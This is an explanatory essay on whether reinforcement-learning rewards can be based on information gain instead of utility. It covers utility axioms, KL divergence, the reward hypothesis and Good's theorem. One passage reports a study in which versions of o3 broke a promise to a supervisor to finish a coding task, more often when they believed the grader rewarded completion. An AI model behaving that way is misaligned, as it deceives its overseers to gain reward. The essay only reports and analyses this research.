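# Whether rewards can be defined over information gain rather than utility

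## Utility, reward and information: what the question asks

A reward is a number that a learning agent receives after acting, and that its designers build or train it to accumulate. The number ordinarily measures how good the result was. Ortega and Braun (2009) write in *A conversion between utility and information* that rewards "typically express desirabilities or preferences over a set of alternatives". This links reward to the older idea of a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number reflecting how much an agent wants it. But a designer could instead reward an agent for finding things out, whether or not the findings are welcome. A robot exploring a building would then earn a reward for discovering whether a corridor is open, even if it turned out to be blocked.

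Does an agent rewarded for information gain act without a utility function, or does it have an unusual one? The answer depends on the definitions of utility, reward and information, which come from economics, computer science and communications engineering respectively.

### Preference and utility

Suppose someone would choose tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Vilfredo Pareto and other early twentieth-century economists, known as "ordinalists", held that such choices are the only secure evidence about utility, and that utility numbers therefore represent only the order of a person's preferences. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and milk would be no more correct than 100, 0 and −8.

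If the ordinalists were right, nobody could sensibly maximise *expected* utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. If tea has utility 1, coffee 0.2 and milk 0, a gamble with even chances of tea and milk has an expected utility of 0.5, which is higher than coffee's utility. Raising coffee's utility to 0.8 keeps the drinks in the same order, but coffee now has a higher utility than the gamble.

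We can solve this problem by looking at choices between gambles as well as between drinks. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and, in a simpler form, to the 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A lottery, in their sense, yields outcomes with stated probabilities. To measure the utility of coffee, we arbitrarily set milk at 0 and tea at 1, then find the lottery between them that the agent considers exactly as good as coffee for certain. If that lottery gives tea with probability 1/5 and milk with probability 4/5, coffee has utility 1/5. For an outcome better than tea, such as hot chocolate, we compare tea for certain with a lottery between hot chocolate and milk. If the agent is indifferent when the two are equally likely, hot chocolate has utility 2, because half of 2 is 1.

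Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this procedure works if and only if the agent's preferences meet certain conditions, which the textbook lists as five:

- *Completeness*: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in a circle. The textbook's Maurice breaks this condition: he would pick Rome over the mountains, home over Rome, and the mountains over home.
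- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B better than C, some lottery between A and C falls between A and B, and another falls between B and C.
- *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, it remains so when the agent faces each of them with the same probability and the same alternative C otherwise.
- *Reduction*: only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, and not the number of stages in the gamble.

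For such an agent, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the agent does. It is unique except for its unit and zero point. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each changes every lottery's expected utility in the same way, which preserves the ranking. Temperature scales also differ in unit and zero point, so 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. For the same reason, it is meaningless to say that tea is five times as good as coffee. But we can say that tea is better than coffee by four times as much as coffee is better than milk, because changing the unit or zero point doesn't affect the ratio between differences.

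The theorem does not restrict what the outcomes can be. They can be drinks, whole histories of an agent's life, or states of knowledge.

### Reward and discounting

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. For example, a robot that collects empty cans might receive +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs out and somebody has to rescue it.

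The agent's aim is not the next reward but the total. Since a total over an endless future can be infinite, designers usually discount. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, the agent maximises the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. At γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Discounting also changes what the agent has reason to do. Take a robot that gets +1 for leaving a maze and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, it does equally well by leaving at step 10 or step 50. With γ = 0.9 the early exit is worth about 0.39 and the late one about 0.006.

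A discounted sum of rewards assigns a number to every possible history, and an agent that maximises its expected value treats this sum as a utility function over histories. Reward and utility are still not interchangeable, because adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour is best, while adding a constant to every utility never does. For example, if the maze robot receives an extra +1 for each step it spends inside, it now gains by staying, because it collects the bonus more often in longer histories.

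### Measuring information

An event of probability *p* has an information content of −log₂ *p* bits. An event with a one in two chance has one bit, an event with a one in eight chance has three, and a certain event has none. The definition uses a logarithm so that the information contents of independent events add when their probabilities multiply. Many researchers call the same quantity surprisal, and *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* treats the two names as synonyms. Entropy measures uncertainty as the average information content of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An even chance between two possibilities has an entropy of one bit, a 90–10 chance has about 0.47 bits, and a certainty has zero.

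The quantities so far describe a single distribution. Learning changes an agent's distribution, and the standard model of this change is Bayesian updating. The agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis. After an observation, the agent multiplies each of these by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and an agent considers the two equally likely. The agent tosses the coin once and sees heads. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability it gives to heads yields 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the first and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the second. Dividing both by their sum gives updated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

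How far did the belief move? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence: the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities, taken under the first set. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two are the same. With the new beliefs first and the old second,

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

This is the information gain from the toss. *Near-optimal experimental design for model selection in systems biology*, which uses the measure to choose laboratory experiments, describes it as the extra bits lost on average by neglecting the data. The paper also notes that the gain depends on data the planner doesn't have when choosing an experiment. The planner must therefore average over the possible results to get the *expected* information gain. For this coin the averaging is trivial, because tails would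 move the belief just as far in the other direction.

The reduction in entropy gives the same figure. The agent's uncertainty about the coin fell from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a drop of 0.53. The two measures agree here because the starting odds were even. They can differ on a single observation, but they are always equal on average.

The order of the two distributions affects the result, and papers differ on which comes first. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the new beliefs first, as above. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022), which catalogues eighteen measures, puts the old beliefs first, which gives 0.74 bits for the same toss. Both conventions are valid, but only the version with new beliefs first averages out to the expected fall in entropy, which is a good reason to prefer it.

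### Two things called information

Each outcome of the toss had probability one half, so the result carried one bit of information. Only 0.53 bits of that were about the coin's bias. The other 0.47 bits came from the coin's randomness, because someone who already knew the bias would still have been that uncertain about the toss.

Information content measures how improbable an event was, while information gain measures how much an agent learned from the event about something it did not know. If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, a thousand tosses have an information content of a thousand bits, but the agent's information gain is zero because its beliefs about the coin never change.

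Writers on surprise have repeatedly found a difference between how improbable an event is and how much an observer learns from it. Wang and colleagues imagine a dartboard on which every point is equally likely to be hit. Each throw lands somewhere very improbable, but someone who understands the board learns nothing from it. Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016), in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, retell an example by Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi about the random black-and-white "snow" on a television with no signal. When the snow first appears, it is unexpected, and the viewer learns from it that something has broken. A minute later the viewer has nothing more to learn, although each new frame is as unpredictable as before. Itti and Baldi therefore call snow "in the long term the most boring of all television programs", even though it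 carries the most information in the sense of improbability.

*Novelty or Surprise?* gives a more abstract case, also adapted from Itti and Baldi. An observer has two models of the world and sees something very unlikely under both. The information content is high, but the observer's beliefs hardly change because the observation does not help to tell the models apart. This requires the two probabilities to be about equal as well as low, since the change in beliefs depends on their *ratio*. An observation with one chance in a million under either model has an information content of about 20 bits but yields no information gain. If it had one chance in a million under one model and one in a billion under the other, it would almost settle which model is right.

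Calculating the information gain therefore requires the agent's whole distribution over hypotheses, not just the observation's information content. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove this for their version of the measure. In an unchanging environment, it equals the average of the observation's information content under each hypothesis, weighted by the agent's old beliefs, minus its actual information content. For the coin, the average of 0.15 and 3.32 bits is 1.74, and subtracting 1 gives their 0.74 bits.

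People easily confuse information gain with information content, partly because the two are sometimes equal. If the unknown is the event itself, seeing the event removes all doubt about it, so the gain equals the content. For example, a toss of the fair coin yields one full bit about how that toss fell. Zarcone and colleagues report a less trivial example from linguistics, where the surprisal of a word equals the KL divergence between the probabilities of possible utterances before and after the listener hears the word. The word is part of the utterance, so hearing it gives the listener information about the whole. A figure for information gain is therefore incomplete unless we specify what the information is about.

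Information gain has a weakness that Wang and colleagues call stubbornness. As data accumulate, each new observation changes beliefs less, so information gain can assign little value to a rare but important event. In their example, discovering the J particle, which has an unusually long lifetime, would barely change a physicist's beliefs about particle lifetimes in general. That seems right, but the result depends on which hypotheses the physicist considers. A physicist who had given some probability to the existence of an unknown kind of particle would have learned a great deal.

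### The two questions

With these terms in hand, the question of whether rewards can rest on information instead of utility splits in two.

*Can utility be converted into information?* The preferences are already given, and the task is to rewrite the utility function as an informational quantity without changing any choice. Ortega and Braun propose a conversion in which reward is the logarithm of an event's probability. Any conversion has to reconcile the two scales, because utility has an arbitrary unit and zero, whereas information content is never negative and is zero for an event that is certain.

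*Can information serve as the reward?* Here the designer starts with an informational quantity computed from the agent's own beliefs or predictions, uses it as the reward in place of points or cans, and then has to ask what the agent has come to prefer as a result. In the purest case, the theoretical knowledge-seeking agents, the utility function contains nothing else. The choice between the two senses of information has practical consequences here. An agent rewarded for information content could toss a fair coin forever and collect a bit each time, while an agent rewarded for information gain about the coin would get nothing from it.

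The main reason to reward information gain is that good utility functions are hard to write down. Winning at chess is easy to specify, but running a household well is not, and designers often arrive at a reward by trial and error, adjusting the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. Rewarding partial measures of success can backfire, as when a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces learns to capture pieces and lose the game. Even a correct reward may come so rarely that the agent goes a long time without receiving one and has nothing to learn from. A reward for information requires no list of good outcomes, and the agent can receive it at every step where there is something left to discover.

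Converting between utility and information has a different appeal, since a shared unit would let a designer weigh the resources needed to find something out directly against the benefit of knowing it. Ortega and Braun have another motive. Observers often see purpose in systems that have no explicit reward signal, and a link between probability and desirability would let them infer preferences from behaviour.

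With either route, the designer still has to make some judgements about what matters when choosing the agent's hypotheses and their initial probabilities. An agent that is uncertain only about a coin's bias will stop receiving reward once it has learned the bias. If it also has hypotheses about the scratches on the coin's surface, it has reason to keep looking.

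## Whether every reward expresses a preference

A short argument seems to settle the question before anyone designs an agent:

1. A reward function ranks the courses of events that an agent is to bring about.
2. If a ranking of lotteries over those courses of events meets the usual axioms, a utility function represents it.
3. So the agent desires, in the formal sense, whatever earns it reward. Information can be what a utility function is about, but it cannot replace one.

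This argument from desirability is correct on one reading, but on that reading "desires" means very little. The argument also leaves open most of what a designer would want to know about rewarding information.

### Reward as a training signal

Rewards rank courses of events mathematically, since every history has a discounted total reward. Whether this ranking is also the agent's own depends on how the agent works. Some agents plan by predicting the rewards that would follow each option and taking the option with the highest expected total. For these agents, the reward sum is the utility function. In many trained systems, however, the reward goes to a training algorithm, which adjusts a neural network so that actions that led to reward become more likely in similar situations. The network itself need not represent the reward.

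Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, bases an objection on this mechanism. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn what the button does, but Turner sees no reason why it should then want to press it, since training has never strengthened any thought about the button. On this view, trained agents will not mainly value their reward, and a reward is a schedule of reinforcement, which is a different kind of thing from a utility function.

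Training that selects for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects equally for whatever accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the building, training favours a robot that seeks red things as much as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people want many other things.

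In a note added in 2023, Turner narrows the objection to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly and use no model of the environment. Other algorithms do pursue reward. Value iteration, which computes the long-run value of every state, would send an agent across the world for a drug if the drug gave enough reward. Turner also grants that training on a wide range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because reward is common to tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets.

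Recent evidence supports this last concession. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents about the company's leaders and the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leaders preferred honesty; the other set reversed this. The models then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model had become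 more sensitive to the grader as training went on.

This does not show that o3 values reward for its own sake. As Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, the measure cannot distinguish a model that wants approval from one that uses approval to protect some other goal. But the evidence does show that we cannot settle by reasoning alone whether a trained model pursues its reward, because the answer varies between models and even between stages of the same training run.

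An agent might also treat rewards as evidence. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes that reward signals are observations from which an agent estimates what is valuable. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even without tasting anything. Such an agent has something like a utility function, but the reward is only one source of information about that function.

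Whether rewarding an agent for information gain makes it curious depends on how the reward is used. An agent that computes its expected information gain and plans to maximise it values information by construction. If information gain is only a training reward, the agent may instead learn to value something that accompanied discovery in the training environment, such as opening doors, and keep opening doors even when there is nothing new behind them.

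### The designer's aim and the agent's reward

Even an agent that does pursue its reward need not share its designer's preferences. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) separates the reward from those preferences with a *fitness function*, which scores an agent's whole life by the standard of the designer or natural selection. It then defines the optimal reward function as the one that leads a given learning agent to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. The agent learns only from the reward and never observes its fitness.

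In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and many did better than the best one based on fitness alone. The best function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst. Every function that beat the fitness-based rewards also penalised thirst, although some others made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent neglected to eat.

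A second experiment produced something close to curiosity. The agent could open two boxes, but they held no food for the first 10,000 steps of its life, and nothing it did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger less when a box was half-open than when both were closed. The agent therefore learned to open boxes before doing so was useful, and was ready when food appeared. The search found this reward without anyone designing one for play, but it could not have found a reward for information, because every candidate depended only on hunger and on whether the boxes were open. The reward gave the agent a fixed liking for opening boxes, which would continue after it had learned all about them.

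The best reward differs from fitness because the agent is a limited learner. An agent that knew its environment and planned perfectly would do best by pursuing fitness itself. A designer can therefore use a reward to help the agent learn, and can reward it for gaining information without valuing information for its own sake.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) draw the same distinction in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, using two characters. Alice has to decide what the task is and then find a reward that conveys it to Bob, a learner who maximises reward. With this distinction, one can still claim that a reward ranks courses of events, but the ranking may match neither Alice's considered view of what is good nor the view Bob ends up with.

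### Which preferences a reward can express

The argument from desirability goes from rewards to preferences, but the best-known principle relating the two goes in the other direction. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If Sutton is right, rewards and rational preferences can express the same goals. If not, rewards can express fewer goals, and some preferences about information might not be expressible as rewards.

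In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) found the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. They take a goal to be a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. One policy, or way of choosing actions, is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the agent always likes the distribution of histories it produces at least as much. They use rewards to compare policies in the same way, by the expected discounted total from some step onwards, and let the discount differ between transitions, where a transition is an observation and the action that follows it.

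If a reward may depend on the whole history, any preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can be expressed as rewards. The axioms give every history a utility *u*, and the designer can set the reward at each step to the change in *u*, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the full history. This is of little use in practice, because the agent or its designer would have to remember the whole history to compute the next reward.

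Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest transition. For a reward of this kind, Bowling and colleagues need one more axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. If the same transition *t* is put in front of two possible futures, A and B, the agent's preference between the lengthened futures must be γ(*t*) times as strong as its preference between A and B, where γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1. For example, if γ(*t*) = 1 and a coin toss decides whether someone sees a good film or a dull one, that person must not care which film has the advertisements before it.

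They prove that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a Markov reward *r* and a discount γ such that

u(*t* followed by *h*) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*) × u(*h*)

for every transition *t* and history *h*, with the expected value of *u* ranking all lotteries as the agent does. (The textbook's reduction condition needs no separate mention, because preferences between probability distributions already ignore how many stages a gamble has.) The theorem also covers a designer who observes different things from the agent and sends it rewards from outside.

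Abel and colleagues showed that some simple tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Always going north is acceptable, as is always going east, but zigzagging is not. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a short proof. If always-north and always-east are both optimal wherever the agent starts, then north and east are both optimal moves in every cell. A policy that goes north in some cells and east in others is then optimal too, so no Markov reward can favour the straight paths over the zigzags. Abel and colleagues also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward.

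If the state also records the agent's last move, a reward of 1 for each repetition expresses the grid task. A preference for information also requires a larger state. Suppose an agent is indifferent between looking into the kitchen and looking into the cellar, but prefers the cellar once it has seen the kitchen. Its preference for the cellar has gone from zero to positive, which no multiplier γ can achieve, so the reward must depend on what the agent already knows as well as on what it sees.

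These results do not refute the argument from desirability. They show that some preferences have no Markov reward, but the argument requires that every reward yield a preference, which is true. An objector could instead reject the axioms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that completeness requires a ranking of any two experiences, although values such as happiness and justice may not be comparable. A reward measured in bits satisfies completeness by valuing a bit about tomorrow's weather the same as a bit about the cause of a disease, which is a substantial value judgement that the unit conceals.

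Independence fails for goals with limits, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose an agent must learn as much as possible while keeping its *expected* damage to one unit or less. Survey A yields 5 bits and does one unit of damage. Survey B yields 10 bits and does two units, so the agent must choose A. If a coin toss decides whether the chosen survey takes place, B yields 5 bits on average with one unit of expected damage, which the limit allows, while A yields only 2.5 bits. The agent now chooses B, although independence requires it to stay with A. No utility function represents this goal, even though the goal is sensible. The limit causes the failure, which would also occur if the surveys yielded money instead of information.

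### Histories and worlds

The argument also assumes that rewards and utilities apply to the same things. Rewards depend on the agent's history, whereas a utility function can depend on the whole world, including facts the agent never observes. For example, someone may care whether a distant forest survives even if they never hear of it again. In *Utility versus Reward function*, Armstrong (2018) works out how much this difference matters.

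If the agent knows how many steps it will live, reward functions and utility functions are equivalent. A utility function can reproduce a reward function by assigning each world the total reward of the history it contains. A reward function can reproduce a utility function by rewarding the agent after every step with the change in its expected utility, calculated as if it would follow a baseline policy from then on. Any fixed policy can serve as the baseline. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final expected utility minus the initial one. The initial value is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent makes the same choices under either function.

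If survival of the forest has utility 1, an agent rewarded for changes in expected utility receives 0.3 when a report raises its estimate that the forest will survive from 50% to 80%. Before the agent reads the report, its expected reward is zero, because a Bayesian agent's possible upward and downward revisions balance on average. The reward therefore only resembles one for information gain, which would be positive whether the news was good or bad.

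With an endless future, the equivalence is only partial. Every bounded, discounted reward function still has a matching utility function, but some utility functions have no matching reward function of that kind. One example is a utility of 1 if the agent never pulls a certain lever and 0 if it ever does. If the baseline policy eventually pulls the lever, expected utility is 0 at every step, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to leave the lever alone. A different baseline helps only if the rewards can grow without limit, because pulling the lever at step 1,000 reduces utility as much as pulling it at step 1, while discounting shrinks any bounded penalty at step 1,000 almost to nothing.

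In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) take the more general approach of dropping rewards and defining utility directly on histories. They work with AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Their utility functions must be *continuous*, which means that later events can change a history's utility less and less as the history gets longer. The lever breaks this condition, because a single pull ruins a history no matter how long the agent has gone without pulling it. Continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists, and without it there may be none. For example, if an agent can collect one prize, worth 1 − 1/*t* at step *t*, and does not discount, then waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing.

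Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history and then stop. Wyeth and Hutter describe two ways to handle them. If stopping means the agent's death, the designer must assign a utility to a history that ends early. If it means ignorance of what comes next, the agent can assume the worst continuation. The two approaches agree for ordinary rewards that are never negative and can be zero, because the worst continuation then adds zero reward.

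The ordinary discounted sum of rewards and the knowledge-seeking agents are both special cases of this framework. Information gain fits easily because an agent's initial probabilities and history determine its beliefs, and therefore how much those beliefs have changed. Accuracy is harder to fit because whether a belief is true depends on the world, so nobody can reward an agent for being right until the truth is known.

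### What "desired" means

The remaining conclusion is that an agent desires whatever earns it reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole reward function expresses, and two functions that express the same preferences mean the same thing. On this view, utility describes what an agent would choose but does not explain why.

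In ordinary English, calling an outcome "desirable" usually makes the stronger claim that it is good, or good for someone. Ortega and Braun's remark that rewards express desirabilities is easy to read this way, and the argument from desirability gets much of its force from this confusion. Its premises are about rankings and numbers, and they don't imply anything about what is good for anyone. De Font Reaulx imagines a man called Kurt who pursues holiness above all else. We can explain everything Kurt does by the value he places on holiness, even if holiness does not exist.

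Almost any behaviour satisfies the bookkeeping sense of having a utility function. If we assign utility 1 to every history in which an agent acts as it is disposed to act, and 0 to all others, the agent maximises expected utility whatever its dispositions are. We therefore can't infer anything about what an agent will do from the fact that it has a utility function in this sense.

A planning agent rewarded for information therefore still has a utility function. But people who propose to reward information rather than utility are rarely trying to avoid this. They want to score what the agent learns instead of how good the outcomes are, and the argument gives no reason against that. They must, however, accept the whole ranking that results. If only bits count, the agent must prefer an experiment that yields 3 bits and floods the laboratory to one that yields 2.9 bits without flooding it.

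## Information as a means and information as an end

An agent can have reason to seek information even if nobody rewards it for learning. A hiker who wants to stay dry checks the forecast because it may change whether she packs a coat, even if she has no interest in the weather itself. The *instrumental value* of information is how much an agent's expected utility rises if it learns something before choosing instead of choosing at once. A good planner already takes this value into account, so a separate reward for information needs further justification.

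### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a note proving that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal Bayesian. He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both follow correctly from their evidence. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that C. D. Broad and John Maynard Keynes had raised much the same problem decades before Ayer, and that others had reached the answer before Good. Ramsey proved a version of it in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note that remained unpublished for more than fifty years after his death, and Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument about repeated bets in 1931.

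Suppose the agent must choose one act *a*, whose utility u(*a*, *h*) depends on which hypothesis *h* is true. If it chooses at once, it expects

max over *a* of Σₕ P(*h*) u(*a*, *h*).

If it first makes an observation with possible results *e*, updates its beliefs and then takes the best act, it expects

Σₑ P(*e*) × [max over *a* of Σₕ P(*h* | *e*) u(*a*, *h*)].

Let *a*\* be the best act without looking. An agent that looks and then takes *a*\* whatever it sees has the same expected utility as one that doesn't look, because a Bayesian's updated probabilities average out to the old ones. If it instead takes the best act for each result, that act is at least as good as *a*\* given the result. The expected utility of looking before choosing is therefore at least as high as that of choosing without looking. It is higher unless some single act is best, or tied for best, after every result that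 might occur.

Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem in *Don't Look Now* with a one-dollar bet at even odds on a horse called Red Rum. Suppose the bettor gives the horse a 55% chance of winning, so that betting has an expected profit of 10 cents. A tipster is equally likely to forecast a win, which would raise the chance to 80%, or a loss, which would lower it to 30%. She would bet after a forecast of a win, with an expected profit of 60 cents, and keep her money after a forecast of a loss. Her expected profit with the tip is therefore 30 cents, so the tip is worth 20 cents to her. A weaker tip that moved the chance to 58% or 52% would be worth nothing, since she would bet in either case. The tip can still mislead her, because the theorem concerns only her expectations beforehand.

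The value of information depends on which acts are available as well as on how far the information moves beliefs. In *Making Information More Valuable*, Whitmeyer (2026) imagines a doctor who is undecided between leaving an injured hand alone and putting it in a cast. Even slight evidence about whether a bone is broken helps her decide. If the insurer also pays for gentle exercises, a safe middle course, slight evidence no longer changes her choice of treatment and becomes worthless, even though it carries as many bits as before.

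### When it is better not to look

Good's proof assumes that looking takes no money or time and causes no missed opportunities. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists some less obvious conditions. The agent's acts must not change the probabilities of the states they depend on. The agent must also be dynamically consistent, meaning that it will later choose as it now plans to, and its prior probabilities must sum to one even over infinitely many possibilities.

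Looking can also change what an outcome is worth. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes someone who would rather read a crime novel than a biography, because of the suspense. If this reader first looks up who the villain is, the biography becomes the better choice, and the reader has lost something by learning a fact for free. Schwarz's other cases involve predictors. A psychologist puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes she thinks you would take if you had no evidence about them. You trust her prediction completely. Someone then offers you a note naming the box with the dollar, and you think the note is 90% likely to be right. If you don't read it, you can expect the full dollar. If you do, you will take the box it names and expect only 90 cents. (Schwarz assumes causal decision theory, on which an agent evaluates acts by what they would bring about.)

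Ahmed and Salow challenge a subtler assumption, that an observer always knows exactly what she has observed. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in 60 directions, and a viewer who can place it only to within one position on either side. She can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and either bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, she thinks each bet has a 50% chance of winning and sensibly declines both. Suppose the hand is at 53. A glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, two of which are even, so she bets on even and loses. She would lose in the same way at every position, so she does better by not looking. If she knew which three positions her glance had left open, she could work out that the hand was at the middle one. An agent that can read an exact record of its own sensor data would therefore avoid this problem.

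The last kind of failure comes from preferences that violate independence, the axiom that adding the same alternative to two options should not reverse their order. Ahmed and Salow use a lottery with tickets numbered 1 to 100. In the first choice, the options are $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 or $1 million on tickets 1 to 11. The second choice is the same, except that tickets 12 to 100 also pay $1 million under both options. Most people choose the $5 million option in the first case and the certain $1 million in the second. Suppose they can first find out, for free, whether the ticket is above 11. If it is, the two options pay the same and the information is useless. If it isn't, the two choices have become identical, so a consistent person must be willing to reverse one of their original decisions, and in that choice they would rather not know.

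Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that the clock and lottery examples do not refute. They argue that a rational agent will make its act *depend* on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up, even if it never learns the answer. For example, a bettor might program a computer to choose her bet according to what metal a coin contains, and never find out herself. For an agent that values information only as a means, a device that matches its acts to the facts is as good as knowing them.

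### Exploring without curiosity

Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers, or "arms", ten times in all. The known arm pays 0.5 per pull. The unknown arm either pays 1 on every pull, which has probability 0.4, or pays nothing on every pull. Staying with the known arm earns 5. A single pull of the unknown arm has an expected payment of only 0.4, so it looks like the worse choice, but it also reveals what the arm will pay from then on. An agent that tests the unknown arm once and then chooses the better arm expects

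0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0 + 9 × 0.5) = 4 + 2.7 = 6.7.

The test costs 0.1 in expected payment and adds an average of 0.2 to each of the nine remaining pulls. It raises the expected total payment whenever at least two pulls remain, so the agent explores even though its only objective is payment. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) extends Good's result to such sequences of choices, proving that giving an agent access to more of its history never lowers the value it expects from its best next action.

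For a perfect planner whose designer cares only about payments, a reward for information is at best unnecessary. The first pull of the unknown arm has an expected information gain of 0.97 bits. With ten pulls left, the planner tests that arm with or without a bonus for those bits. With only one pull left, it should take the 0.5, but a bonus of more than about 0.1 per bit would make it pull the unknown arm instead. It would then lose 0.1 on average for information it can never use.

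An agent that looks only one pull ahead compares 0.5 with 0.4, never tries the unknown arm and ends with 5. With a bonus of 0.2 per bit of information, it values the first pull of the unknown arm at about 0.59, tests it and earns 6.7 on average. The bonus makes up for the agent's failure to look further ahead, but it would also lead the agent to test the unknown arm if only one pull remained, when the information would be useless.

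Defenders of information rewards usually argue that every real agent is short-sighted, because exact planning is intractable. With ten arms, two possible results per pull and twenty pulls, there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, possible sequences of pulls and results. Some problems have shortcuts, since many sequences leave the agent with the same beliefs, but a robot in an unfamiliar building has far more than ten options and may not know what tasks it will face next week. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *To know or not to know?* that curiosity makes living creatures learn about their surroundings when they could not compute what the knowledge will be worth. On this argument, a reward for information is a rule of thumb, and a designer should judge it by how well it substitutes for the planning the agent cannot do.

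### Paying for useless news

Psychologists considered the idea of an end in itself long before engineers did. In the first half of the twentieth century, Clark Hull's drive theory explained all behaviour as an attempt to relieve biological needs such as hunger. *On what motivates us* describes two findings that were hard to reconcile with this theory: hungry rats endured electric shocks to explore a new place, and Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles without any reward. Harlow coined the term "intrinsic motivation" for the monkeys' behaviour, according to *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*. He also found that monkeys rewarded for playing with the puzzles later explored them less on their own initiative than monkeys that had received no reward.

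Harlow's experiments are weak evidence about information, because a monkey may just like handling latches. Later researchers isolated information by offering news that the subject could not use. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (2009), Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka trained two monkeys to choose between coloured targets by moving their eyes. A few seconds after each choice, the monkey got a large or a small drink of water, with equal probability whichever target it had chosen. Before the water came, one target produced a symbol that showed which drink was coming, while the other produced a random symbol. One monkey chose the informative target about 80% of the time and the other nearly always. The monkeys preferred information about the water rather than improbable events as such, since both targets led to unpredictable symbols.

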